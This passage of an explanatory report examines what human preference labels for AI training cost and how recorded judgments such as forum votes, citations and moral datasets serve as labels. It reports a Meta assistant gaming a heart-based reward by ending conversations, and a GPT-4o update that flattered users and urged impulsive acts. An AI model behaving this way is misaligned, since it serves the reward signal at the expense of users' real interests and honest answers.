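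Their actual pace was slower than the time per pair suggests. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all. If there were 20, each produced about 125 labels a week, which takes only about ten hours even at 5 minutes per label. They may have worked part-time, or training, instructions and checks may have taken up the rest of the week. At about 6,000 labels per person per year, 30 billion labels would take 5 million person-years, four times the highest estimate above.

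These figures assume one label per passage. Having three people judge each passage independently, to catch mistakes, would cost three times as much.

Many AI companies could afford a smaller collection. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, mostly with responses written by language models, and didn't have to pay for the labels that came with them. At their own annotators' rates, 40 million new labels would cost $4 million to $28 million and take between 110,000 and 3.3 million hours. But 40 million labels spread over 15 trillion tokens would be one for every 375,000 tokens, about the length of four novels. Labeling every 500-token passage would take 750 times as many labels.

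### The price with experts

Experts cost more and often need longer. Suppose an expert earns $150 an hour and takes 20 minutes to judge a passage. Each label then costs $50, and 30 billion labels cost $1.5 trillion and take 10 billion hours. Both inputs are assumptions. If experts needed only 5 minutes, the total would be $375 billion and 2.5 billion hours.

The hours are a bigger obstacle than the money. If the world has about 13 million physicians, each would have to contribute roughly 770 hours, or 19 full working weeks away from patients. A million physicians, roughly the number in the United States, would need five years of full-time work. A million physicists would need just as long, and the world probably has fewer than a million.

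Mercor, which hires professionals to train and evaluate AI models, has the largest relevant network of experts. It includes more than 5 million experts across all fields, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. To complete 10 billion hours of work, each of them would have to work 2,000 hours, or full-time for a year, whatever their specialty.

But most passages on the web don't need a physician or a physicist. If 1% do, the project needs only 300 million expert labels, which would cost $15 billion and take 100 million hours. That is less than 8 hours for each of 13 million physicians, or 100 hours for each of a million physicists. A very rich company could pay for it. Persuading a whole profession to take part would be harder, and if fewer people volunteered, each would have to do much more.

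Here are the label counts for all three meanings, with sentences and 500-token passages listed separately, priced at the same rates:

| Meaning of "comparable" | Labels for 15 trillion tokens | At $0.10 to $0.70 each | At $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 500-token passage | 30 billion | $3 billion to $21 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| One per 25-token sentence | 600 billion | $60 billion to $420 billion | $30 trillion |
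| One per token | 15 trillion | $1.5 trillion to $10.5 trillion | $750 trillion |
| Equal information | At least 43 trillion | $4.3 trillion to $30 trillion | $2,150 trillion |

Judging a sentence should take less time than judging a passage, so the figures in the sentence row are probably too high. Even so, expert labels for every sentence would cost far more than any company's budget, and the last two expert figures are many times the world's annual economic output.

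### What experts earn, and how many labels the market can supply

The assumed $150 an hour is within the range that companies offered in late 2026. Recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At $170 an hour, a 20-minute label would cost about $57, raising the total to $1.7 trillion.

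Pay for medical work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects rates from platforms' public job boards, compares medicine and nursing listings from 15 platforms between November 7 and December 4, 2026. The median was $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. 30 billion labels would cost $1.8 trillion at the higher rate and $370 billion at the lower one. The category combines physicians with nurses, so part of the difference may come from the mix of professions. These are also advertised rates, which don't show how many hours of work an expert will get.

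| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Some of these gaps arise because platforms recruit in different countries, but the gap was still large for jobs open to US residents. Among those jobs in law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. For mathematics and science jobs open to US residents, the median across platforms was $90 an hour.

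Experts' pay is also only part of what a developer spends. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. If an expert earns $150 an hour and the platform keeps a third of what the customer pays, the customer pays $225 an hour, and the $1.5 trillion becomes $2.25 trillion.

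The market has grown fast. Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. Riley reports that Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June. That figure projects recent revenue over a full year, which is why it is more than twice the half-year total. Bloomberg reported that Scale AI, an older and larger competitor, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and had forecast $2 billion for 2025.

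Those sums buy far fewer labels than the proposals need. Suppose Mercor earned $2 billion in a year, paid two-thirds of it to experts at $150 an hour, and had them only judge passages, spending 20 minutes on each. They would work 8.9 million hours and produce about 27 million labels. At that pace, 30 billion labels would take more than 1,100 years, and the 300 million for the 1% case would take about 11 years. Collecting 300 million labels is feasible if the market keeps growing, although Mercor's experts also write test questions, build evaluations and do other work that developers currently prefer to buy.

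A developer who ordered billions of labels would probably pay more than today's rates. Current recruits are willing to work at those rates, but to get more hours, platforms would have to attract busier or less interested specialists, and new ones can't be trained quickly.

### What developers already spend on human data

Developers may already spend more on human data than on the computing for a model's final training run. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that labeling cost 3.1 times as much in 2024. They divided the estimated total revenue of the main labeling companies, such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, by the reported computing costs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

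Revenue is a rough proxy for what those models' labels cost. It covers all work for all customers, including work unrelated to the listed models, but excludes what developers spent on their own labeling teams, so it could be too high or too low.

The ratio understates what developers spend on computing, so it isn't a fair comparison of budgets. Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that they count only final runs, which leaves out the cost of building data centers and of earlier research, such as smaller experiments and failed attempts. If developers spent more than 3.1 times as much on all their computing as on final runs, computing was the larger expense. That seems quite possible, given how many experiments go into a new model.

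Their growth estimate is harder to believe. They report that labeling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold. If combined revenue had grown 88-fold, all the labeling companies together would have earned only tens of millions of dollars in 2023. But Scale was already a large company that year, and it earned $870 million in 2024. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates, which one very young company can dominate. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor accounts for most of it and don't expect such growth to continue.

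Zhu and Kang also give figures for two individual models. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training samples in its reinforcement learning stage. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 samples, which would have cost $60,000 at the same price. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the computing if their prices were ten times too high. But the developers of MiniMax-M1 didn't publish what they paid for data, and Zhu and Kang grant that the $100 applies only if a person labeled each sample; a sample that another model produced could cost almost nothing.

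Their estimate does support the narrower claim that developers willingly spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on human data, much of it on small amounts of expensive expert work. $1 billion buys 10 million labels at $100 each, or between 1.4 billion and 10 billion labels at Skywork's prices. Developers could therefore already have billions of cheap labels if they thought those were worth more than the expert work.

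### Research that skilled raters would have made possible

A shortage of skilled raters was already limiting research before this market took off. In 2022, two recent graduates who were considering starting a company to supply human-made data interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. One researcher said their team had given up on many projects because it couldn't get good enough human feedback.

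One of those projects would have collected human feedback on the quality of computer code, but judging code well takes software engineers, and their time was too expensive. The same researcher would have liked scores from 1 to 10 but didn't trust the raters to give them reliably, so the team often settled for preference pairs. The team was willing to pay about three times its current rate for much better feedback. Several others said similar things, though less strongly.

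Money wouldn't have solved all of the researchers' problems, and a price per label doesn't include the work that project teams did themselves. Someone who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, estimated that data collection took about 60% of the team's effort. OpenAI staff said that skilled raters were hard to get for regular hours, and that a small fraction of the raters often produced most of the data. Improving quality took the researchers' own time, because they had to explain what they wanted and check the raters' work. Another project spent a month screening raters, revising instructions and writing examples for quality checks.

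The interviews are weaker evidence of a general shortage than these stories suggest. The two founders dropped their plan because they found too little demand. Most researchers they spoke to were fairly happy with their existing suppliers, and no laboratory told them that human data was its main bottleneck.

The code project would probably be affordable today. At the $120 an hour that recruiters offered software engineers in October 2026, 100,000 judgments of 20 minutes each would cost $4 million, which is very little for a leading AI company, though a lot for an academic laboratory. That many labels would be enough to train a reward model for one narrow task, but would provide only one label for every 150 million tokens of the example corpus.

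### What the text itself would have cost

Labels look expensive next to pretraining text because developers get most of the text for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to pay people to write that text. They argue that the writers deserve compensation, and they chose low figures so that nobody could accuse them of exaggerating.

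They ignore the quality of the text and count only words. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed but one that leaves no time for thought, research or editing. For pay, they use $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. The cost is then

$$\text{cost in dollars} = \frac{\text{words}}{30 \times 60} \times 3.85$$

A 2,000-word blog post takes an estimated 1.1 hours to write and costs about $4. The same method gives about two hours for Kandpal and Raffel's own paper, which they note took considerably longer.

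They applied this method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and estimated training costs from earlier figures for hardware, energy and, for some models, staff salaries. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. Their summary gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times, but the ratio for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000, partly because that model was unusually cheap to train. For eight of the ten companies they looked at, the text would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and for three it would have cost more than a full year's revenue.

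Good text costs much more than this to produce. Their method values the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560. Its publisher spent almost 400 times as much on the 15th edition, $32 million, not counting printing. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum for any text that somebody had to research or edit.

By this method, writing the 15 trillion tokens in our example corpus, or about 11.25 trillion words, would take 6.25 billion hours and cost $24 billion. A 500-token passage would take 12.5 minutes and cost $0.80. An ordinary label costs $0.10 to $0.70, or between one-eighth and seven-eighths as much as the passage. At *Britannica*'s cost of $0.80 per word, the same passage would cost $300, compared with $50 for an expert's verdict on it.

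By this measure, 30 billion labels aren't out of proportion to the text they would accompany. Judging a passage is usually cheaper than writing it, whether the writer is an amateur or an expert. But developers never had to pay for most of the writing, because people had already written it and put it online for their own reasons. Labels could be just as cheap only where people have likewise already recorded their judgments.

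## Using judgments people have already recorded

People constantly record judgments for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. They vote on forum answers, tell strangers who was in the wrong in a quarrel, cite some papers and ignore others, and decide court cases. Turning these records into labels requires little more than downloading and cleaning them. But the people who made them were answering different questions from the developer's, so the developer has to work out how far a vote or a citation reflects quality.

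### How much there is

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT opened in 2016, made about 40 million moral decisions. In each, a driverless car was about to kill somebody, and the visitor chose whom it should spare. The scenarios varied a few features, such as the number, age and species of the victims, so the data cover those trade-offs in detail but don't cover other moral questions, such as those about white lies or unpaid debts.

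Reddit's forum "Am I the Asshole?" covers much more of ordinary life. People describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users give their verdicts. Psychologists have analyzed 11 million of these comments. However, the commenters are self-selected and hear only one side of each story. Researchers have also extracted dilemmas from online posts in which someone weighs two options, such as keeping or leaving a job. The situations are realistic, but many of the posts contain no verdict on which option was better.

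People's choices can also serve as labels. *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) asked for records of at least a thousand people making real decisions in simple circumstances, and the suggestions included auctions, elections, online dating and gambling. But a choice doesn't always show what a person thinks is good, since someone who bets the rent money probably wouldn't call it a good decision.

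Another proposal would use law as the source of values. A program would break each court decision into the situation, the actions open to the person, the one they took and the court's ruling on it. For example, a financial adviser could have put a client's savings into a cheap fund but picked one that paid the adviser a commission, and the court ruled that this broke the duty to put the client first. Lawyers would label a small set of cases by hand, mainly to check the models that extract the rest. Statutes, regulations and contracts would supply further text.

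Unlike a vote, a court ruling comes with reasons, and the judge has heard both sides. Supporters of using rulings also argue that law is the only legitimate source of a society's values, because democracies make it through an accepted procedure and have courts to settle disputes about it, while ethics has neither. But the law allows much that most people consider wrong, such as lying to a friend. Some old rulings upheld slavery, so somebody would have to decide which precedents still count. Disputes settled privately leave no ruling, so published cases are not a typical sample of human conduct.

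Developers have used forum votes more than any other recorded judgments. Researchers have drawn about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. These pairs, the Moral Machine decisions and the Reddit comments total 66 million labels, about 0.2% of the 30 billion needed to label every 500-token passage in a 15-trillion-token corpus.

### Turning votes into preference pairs

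Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced an extra stage of training that they called preference model pretraining. A reward model first trained on millions of pairs from public websites, and then on the few thousand pairs that people had labeled for the task at hand. The public data came from three places:

- **Stack Exchange:** 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question, with different scores. An answer's score was $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes therefore scored 4.
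- **Reddit:** 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment, where the one with more upvotes won.
- **Wikipedia:** 1.4 million pairs of page sections before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism, where the repaired version won.

The extra stage helped most when task labels were scarce, but with 500 labeled pairs it helped only models with more than about a billion parameters. It also worked better when Askell and colleagues discarded part of the ranking by marking the winner of each pair as good and the loser as bad, then training the model to prefer the correct mark for each text. With 500 task labels, this version was about five percentage points more accurate than training on the rankings. They think this is because a model that has learned one community's detailed ranking must partly unlearn it before learning another's.

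Four years later, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, asked what happens when the number of votes grows. They worked mainly at Alibaba, on the team that develops the Qwen models. Their recipe is simpler:

1. Take a question with at least two replies.
2. Subtract each reply's downvotes from its upvotes, and count acceptance by the person who asked as one more upvote.
3. Pick two replies with different totals and label the higher one as better.
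4. Train a reward model on the pair, with the same Bradley-Terry loss as in RLHF.

Most posts on Stack Exchange have only one reply, and many replies have no votes, so a large part of the archive yields no pairs of replies to compare.

To choose a source, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested how often it picked the better of two responses. Guessing would score 50%.

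| Training votes | Preferences of chatbot users | Questions with a known answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are collections of tests for reward models, covering conversation, safety, code and reasoning. Data from Stack Exchange gave the best results on every test. Wang and colleagues credit the site's strict moderation, which removes replies without substance. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they used an existing reward model to remove pairs that it ranked differently from the voters. This improved the results from the Quora data on all the tests but made little difference to those from the Stack Exchange data on most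 of them.

Votes on mathematics alone worked about as well as votes on all subjects. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences don't depend on the subject. The data also fit a narrower reading, that members of a well-moderated site reward similar things, such as relevance and care, whatever the subject.

Pairs that differed by one or two votes trained a model about as well as pairs that differed by eleven or more. The model trained on the closer pairs scored lower on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%) but higher on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%). By contrast, *VPO* (2024), an earlier method, uses the vote totals to compute the probability that the first reply is really better, so a narrow win counts as a less certain label than a wide one.

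### What improved with more votes

Wang and colleagues then collected every pair they could from Stack Exchange, about 15 million. Buying that many human labels would have cost $1.5 million to $10.5 million, at Skywork's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 each. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on 12 test sets. The results fell into three groups.

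**Finding flaws.** These tests pair a sound response with one that reads well but has a factual error, wanders off the topic or leaves something out. The loss fell as a power law at every model size. If $N$ is the number of training pairs, a power law has the form

$$L(N) = a N^{-b},$$

so each doubling of the data reduces the loss by the same percentage. Suppose $b$ is 0.1. Then each doubling cuts the loss by about 7%, and cutting it in half takes about 1,000 times as much data. Starting from 15 million pairs, that would be 15 billion. Improvement is predictable, but it gets expensive.

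Tests of **objective knowledge** pair a correct response with an incorrect one, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of these tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some and got worse on harder ones. Only the largest model improved on all of them. A vote doesn't record why an answer is right, so the model probably needs enough existing knowledge to infer what the voters were responding to.

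**Subjective preference.** In these tests, the better response is the one that people, or GPT-4 acting as a judge, preferred. More votes didn't help, and the loss rose for some models. The result was the same whether the verdicts came from casual users of a chatbot website, trained annotators or GPT-4.

The third result is the most discouraging for learning human values from votes, because scaling up to 15 million votes brought no clear gain where answers can't be checked with rules, programs or searches. Wang and colleagues point out that developers need reward models most in these cases, since they can already check many objective answers.

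Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to style. As training went on, length and formatting had less effect on the models' judgments, while many of the people and models that supplied the test verdicts favored long, elaborate responses. After correcting for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. But the scores still didn't improve with more training data, which Wang and colleagues don't explain. Perhaps no single scale fits the preferences of both Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users.

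The votes were still useful as a starting point. Wang and colleagues trained the finished models further on ordinary preference data. With about 7,000 human-labeled comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking correct mathematical solutions was 77.2% if it had trained on the votes first and 69.9% if it hadn't. With 800,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap shrank to less than four points, and on several other tests training on the votes first made the model slightly worse. So recorded votes can replace some purchased labels, mainly for developers who have few labels.

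### What a vote measures besides quality

A vote total depends first on how many people saw the answer. Suppose 5% of readers upvote a good answer and 2% upvote a mediocre one. If 1,000 people read the mediocre answer and 200 read the good one, the mediocre answer gets 20 votes and the good one gets 10. An answer gets more readers if the question is popular, the author is well known or the answer appears at the top of the page.

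Timing has the same effect. Everyone who visits a question can see an answer posted within the hour, while hardly anyone may read a better one posted a year later. Sites that sort answers by votes also widen an early lead. In medicine, an old answer can keep the votes it earned under a treatment guideline that has since changed.

Style is easier to measure. In the Stack Exchange data, longer replies weakly tend to get more votes, which may partly reflect quality, since a long reply usually took more effort. The models exaggerated this tendency. Early in training, they picked the reply voters preferred in 82% of pairs where it was the longer one, but in only 57% where it was the shorter one. The second figure rose slowly with further training while the first stayed roughly level, so a model trained on fewer votes would have mostly learned to prefer longer replies.

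Finally, the result depends on who votes. Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes, tries to allow for this. Its algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate, and $f_u f_n$ is high when the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal to people regardless of viewpoint. Suppose three-quarters of the raters belong to one political camp and the rest to another. A note that everyone in the larger camp and nobody in the smaller one finds helpful gets 75% approval. A note that 60% of each camp finds helpful gets 60% approval but has a higher $i_n$.

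*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes simulating how different users would rate each draft note, then using $i_n$ as the reward for the model that writes the notes. This would stop the larger camp from setting the standard alone, but it wouldn't correct an error that both camps share.

### When user ratings became a reward

Companies that run chatbots already have recorded judgments, because users can react to any reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that users gave to messages from Meta's assistant, partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week later.

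Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the 100,000 messages with hearts in the training set correspond to roughly 100 million messages. The training set also contained 900,000 messages without a heart. At the 0.1% rate, collecting 30 billion hearts would take 30 trillion messages. A missing heart is also poor evidence of what people think of a message, since most people never react to anything.

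A reward model trained on this data predicted users' behavior well. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often people gave hearts. Han and colleagues then combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, giving it a different weight in each, and tested them with real users.

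| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one case it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and it didn't take malicious users or careless labelers to cause it.

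OpenAI had a more public failure with a similar signal. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic in harmful ways. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

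The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. It also said that memory of earlier conversations can worsen sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

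Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' judgment. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the test results are good.

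The user test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. A developer who uses recorded judgments as labels needs a different kind of judgment to check the result, which a few experts provided in this case.

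### Votes on questions that voters can't check

A person can usually tell whether a reply was pleasant. Whether it gave the right dose of a drug is another matter. A vote is evidence that an answer is correct only to the extent that correct answers are more likely to get one:

$$\text{strength of evidence} = \frac{P(\text{upvote} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{upvote} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

If readers can't tell the difference, the ratio is 1, and a thousand upvotes provide no more evidence than one. But a few readers who can tell may be enough to make the votes informative. Suppose 101 people choose independently between a correct and a wrong answer. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being able to check, and those who can't check pick at random. The correct answer then gets 55% of the votes on average and wins the majority about 84% of the time.

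If the wrong answer sounds more confident, and 60% of those who can't check choose it for that reason, the correct answer's expected share drops to 46% and it wins only about 21% of the time. With more voters it would win even less often, because chance has less effect on the result of a larger vote. Votes on expert questions therefore mislead when a common cue pushes non-experts in one direction, though they work when non-experts' mistakes cancel out.

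Stack Exchange is a favorable case because many of its questions are about programming, where the person who asked can run the code, and its mathematics site attracts people who can follow a proof. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. Before the training on about 7,000 comparisons, learning from votes had raised the largest model's accuracy by about seven points on mathematics and eight on programming. On GPQA, a set of difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions written by specialists, it had raised accuracy by two points, from 57.7% to 59.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

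Meta's reaction data gave a less favorable result. Users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, but Han and colleagues found that the reward model trained on these reactions was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

Expert subjects also have fewer recorded judgments to collect. Most Stack Exchange content comes from its programming and mathematics sites. More than 170 other sites, including those on physics and medicine, have relatively few questions each.

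### Citations and journals as expert votes

Researchers also record judgments when they cite a paper or accept it for a journal, and these judgments at least come from people in the field. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 preference pairs from 2.1 million preprints. They paired papers from the same field and period, and labeled the one with clearly more citations as preferred. The matching removes some of the advantage of older papers and busier fields.

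The model sees only titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them and picks a winner. Tong and colleagues count its answer as right only if it picks the same paper when they swap the order. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% overall and from 64.4% to 81.2% in physics. GPT-5.4, without this training, reached 77.4% in physics. The trained model's performance held up on papers from 2025, which are newer than its training data. Training only on computer science raised accuracy in physics to just 70.9%, so knowledge of the field's own record mattered.

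Tong and colleagues also tested the trained model on other measures of success. It picked the submission with better review scores at a machine learning conference in 88.5% of pairs, and the paper with more online attention in 86.3%. They take this as a sign that the model has learned something general about scientific value, though a model that had only learned which topics attract interest would also do well on all three measures. The advantage from training persisted when they compared papers linked to the same researcher or on closely related topics, so reputation and broad topic are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

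Citations are also flawed as labels because they take years to accumulate, and papers in prestigious journals or by well-connected authors get more of them. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, raise these objections and use journals instead. They sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, reduced each paper to its research question and theoretical framing, and trained models to predict the tier. A few thousand papers per field were enough for training. The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

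In management, Gong and colleagues could compare the models with people. The best model placed 59.2% of the ideas in the right tier, while a majority vote among 48 journal editors and editorial board members, with ties left out, placed 41.6% correctly. Individual reviewers agree very little with one another, but Gong and colleagues argue that thousands of their noisy decisions add up to a consistent standard, which a model can learn from the published record.

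The models had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on thousands of examples of the tier system used in the test, while each editor judged eight ideas from experience. Each idea also received only about three expert ratings on average, which is a very small sample of expert opinion. The label is a journal's tier, which Gong and colleagues call a proxy for quality.

Citation impact and journal impact seem to reflect different qualities. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers on seven dimensions, including these two. The other dimensions accounted for 74% of the variation in citation impact but only 17% of the variation in journal impact. A developer would have to make a value judgment to choose between the two records.

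Both records are much smaller than needed. Even if only 1% of passages in the example corpus required an expert, that would be 300 million expert labels, more than 400 times the number of pairs that Tong and colleagues obtained from 2.1 million papers. The labels can teach a model which ideas researchers in a field find interesting, but a patient or a physicist would want to know whether a paper is correct. Papers that are interesting, published in well-regarded journals and widely cited can still be wrong. A model that reads only an abstract has no calculation to check, and Gong and colleagues deliberately removed the methods and results.

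## Asking people directly: disagreement and noise in ordinary judgments

Votes and citations reflect whatever question the voters or authors had in mind. A developer who needs answers to a particular question can pay people for them. The Commonsense Norm Bank, with 1.7 million examples, is the largest collection of moral judgments that researchers have built for training a language model. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Delphi*, along with a model of the same name that takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict. The model rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad.

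### How the Norm Bank came together, and what Delphi learned from it

Jiang and colleagues collected few new judgments for the Norm Bank. They combined five existing datasets in which paid workers had judged everyday situations, many taken from Reddit, and used programs to turn the material into questions and answers. For example, one worker wrote that it is kind to protect other people's feelings. This became a statement for the model to accept, and a program changed "kind" to "rude" to make a second statement for the model to reject. Other programs varied the punctuation and wording, or added context from the original stories. The 1.7 million examples therefore come from a smaller number of separate human judgments.

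People who checked Delphi's answers accepted 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general model of the time. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a 2025 article by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, reports 92.8% for Delphi and 79.5% for GPT-4. The researchers take the gap as evidence that general training doesn't fully teach a model to predict moral judgments. But Delphi had trained on examples from the same sources and in the same format as the test questions. GPT-3's score in the later tests rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, so much of its disadvantage came from unfamiliarity with the task. That fits Dearnaley's view that language models already contain a good deal of information about what people approve of.

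The most useful result on data volume is how little Delphi needed. It reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training examples (fewer than 2,000) and 93.2% with all of them, so a thousand times as many labels roughly halved its errors.

Those errors included some that people would rarely make. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that users began posting flawed verdicts almost immediately after Delphi's developers put it online in October 2021. The developers then updated the software to stop it from producing racist and sexist judgments. Later they tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have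 the right, it rejected only 0.2%, so it may have read some of the original statements as descriptions of the world. It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

Targeted labels helped with the first problem. The team took about 78,000 questions that users had typed into the website, many of them about gender, race or religion, and had at least three people check Delphi's answer to each. Adding these labels to the training data cut the rejection rate from 1.3% to 0.7%.

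Fraser and colleagues asked whose morality Delphi had learned. They gave it questionnaires that psychologists use to compare people's moral outlooks, and its answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. One would expect roughly the same of young, English-speaking North Americans, and the annotators appear to have been mostly white, educated Americans. The match is only suggestive, because the researchers had to reword the questionnaires heavily. Before the rewording, Delphi agreed with every statement in one of them.

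### Whether the labels are moral judgments at all

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that a few words can't fully describe a situation. "Stealing money if you are bored" leaves out who is stealing, from whom and with what consequences. Context can change the judgment, and they cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

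They also point out that many of the verdicts aren't about morality. Delphi's verdict that it's bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy is about health. It outputs "you shouldn't" for both drinking coffee while pregnant and drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first is a medical question and the second a religious one. A model trained on such labels can't distinguish these kinds of "shouldn't".

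Their broadest objection is to averaging people's moral judgments. In a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no such answer to measure, and that the average view can be one that later generations find appalling, as with slavery. They call a model like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy" because moral views improve through debate, and people have nobody to debate with when a machine gives the verdict.

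Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They describe the Norm Bank as a record of what certain people think, without endorsing it, and they agree that a model trained on a crowd's judgments will inherit the crowd's prejudices. Their remedy comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed using moral principles and judgments about particular cases to correct each other. They built a version of Delphi that combines its predictions with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". It did 3.7% better on a set of deliberately provocative questions and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. But somebody has to choose the rules, so this approach moves some of the value judgments from the crowd to the researchers.

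### Telling mistakes from real differences

Two people may label the same answer differently because one misread it, or because they want different things. Developers would like to remove the first kind of disagreement and keep a record of the second. Most datasets make that impossible, because they contain one label per item and no information about who gave it.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and stated values, and had them talk to 21 language models about topics of their choice. Participants were encouraged to raise subjects that mattered to them or that people around them disagreed about. At the start of each of the 8,011 conversations, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider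 from "terrible" to "perfect".

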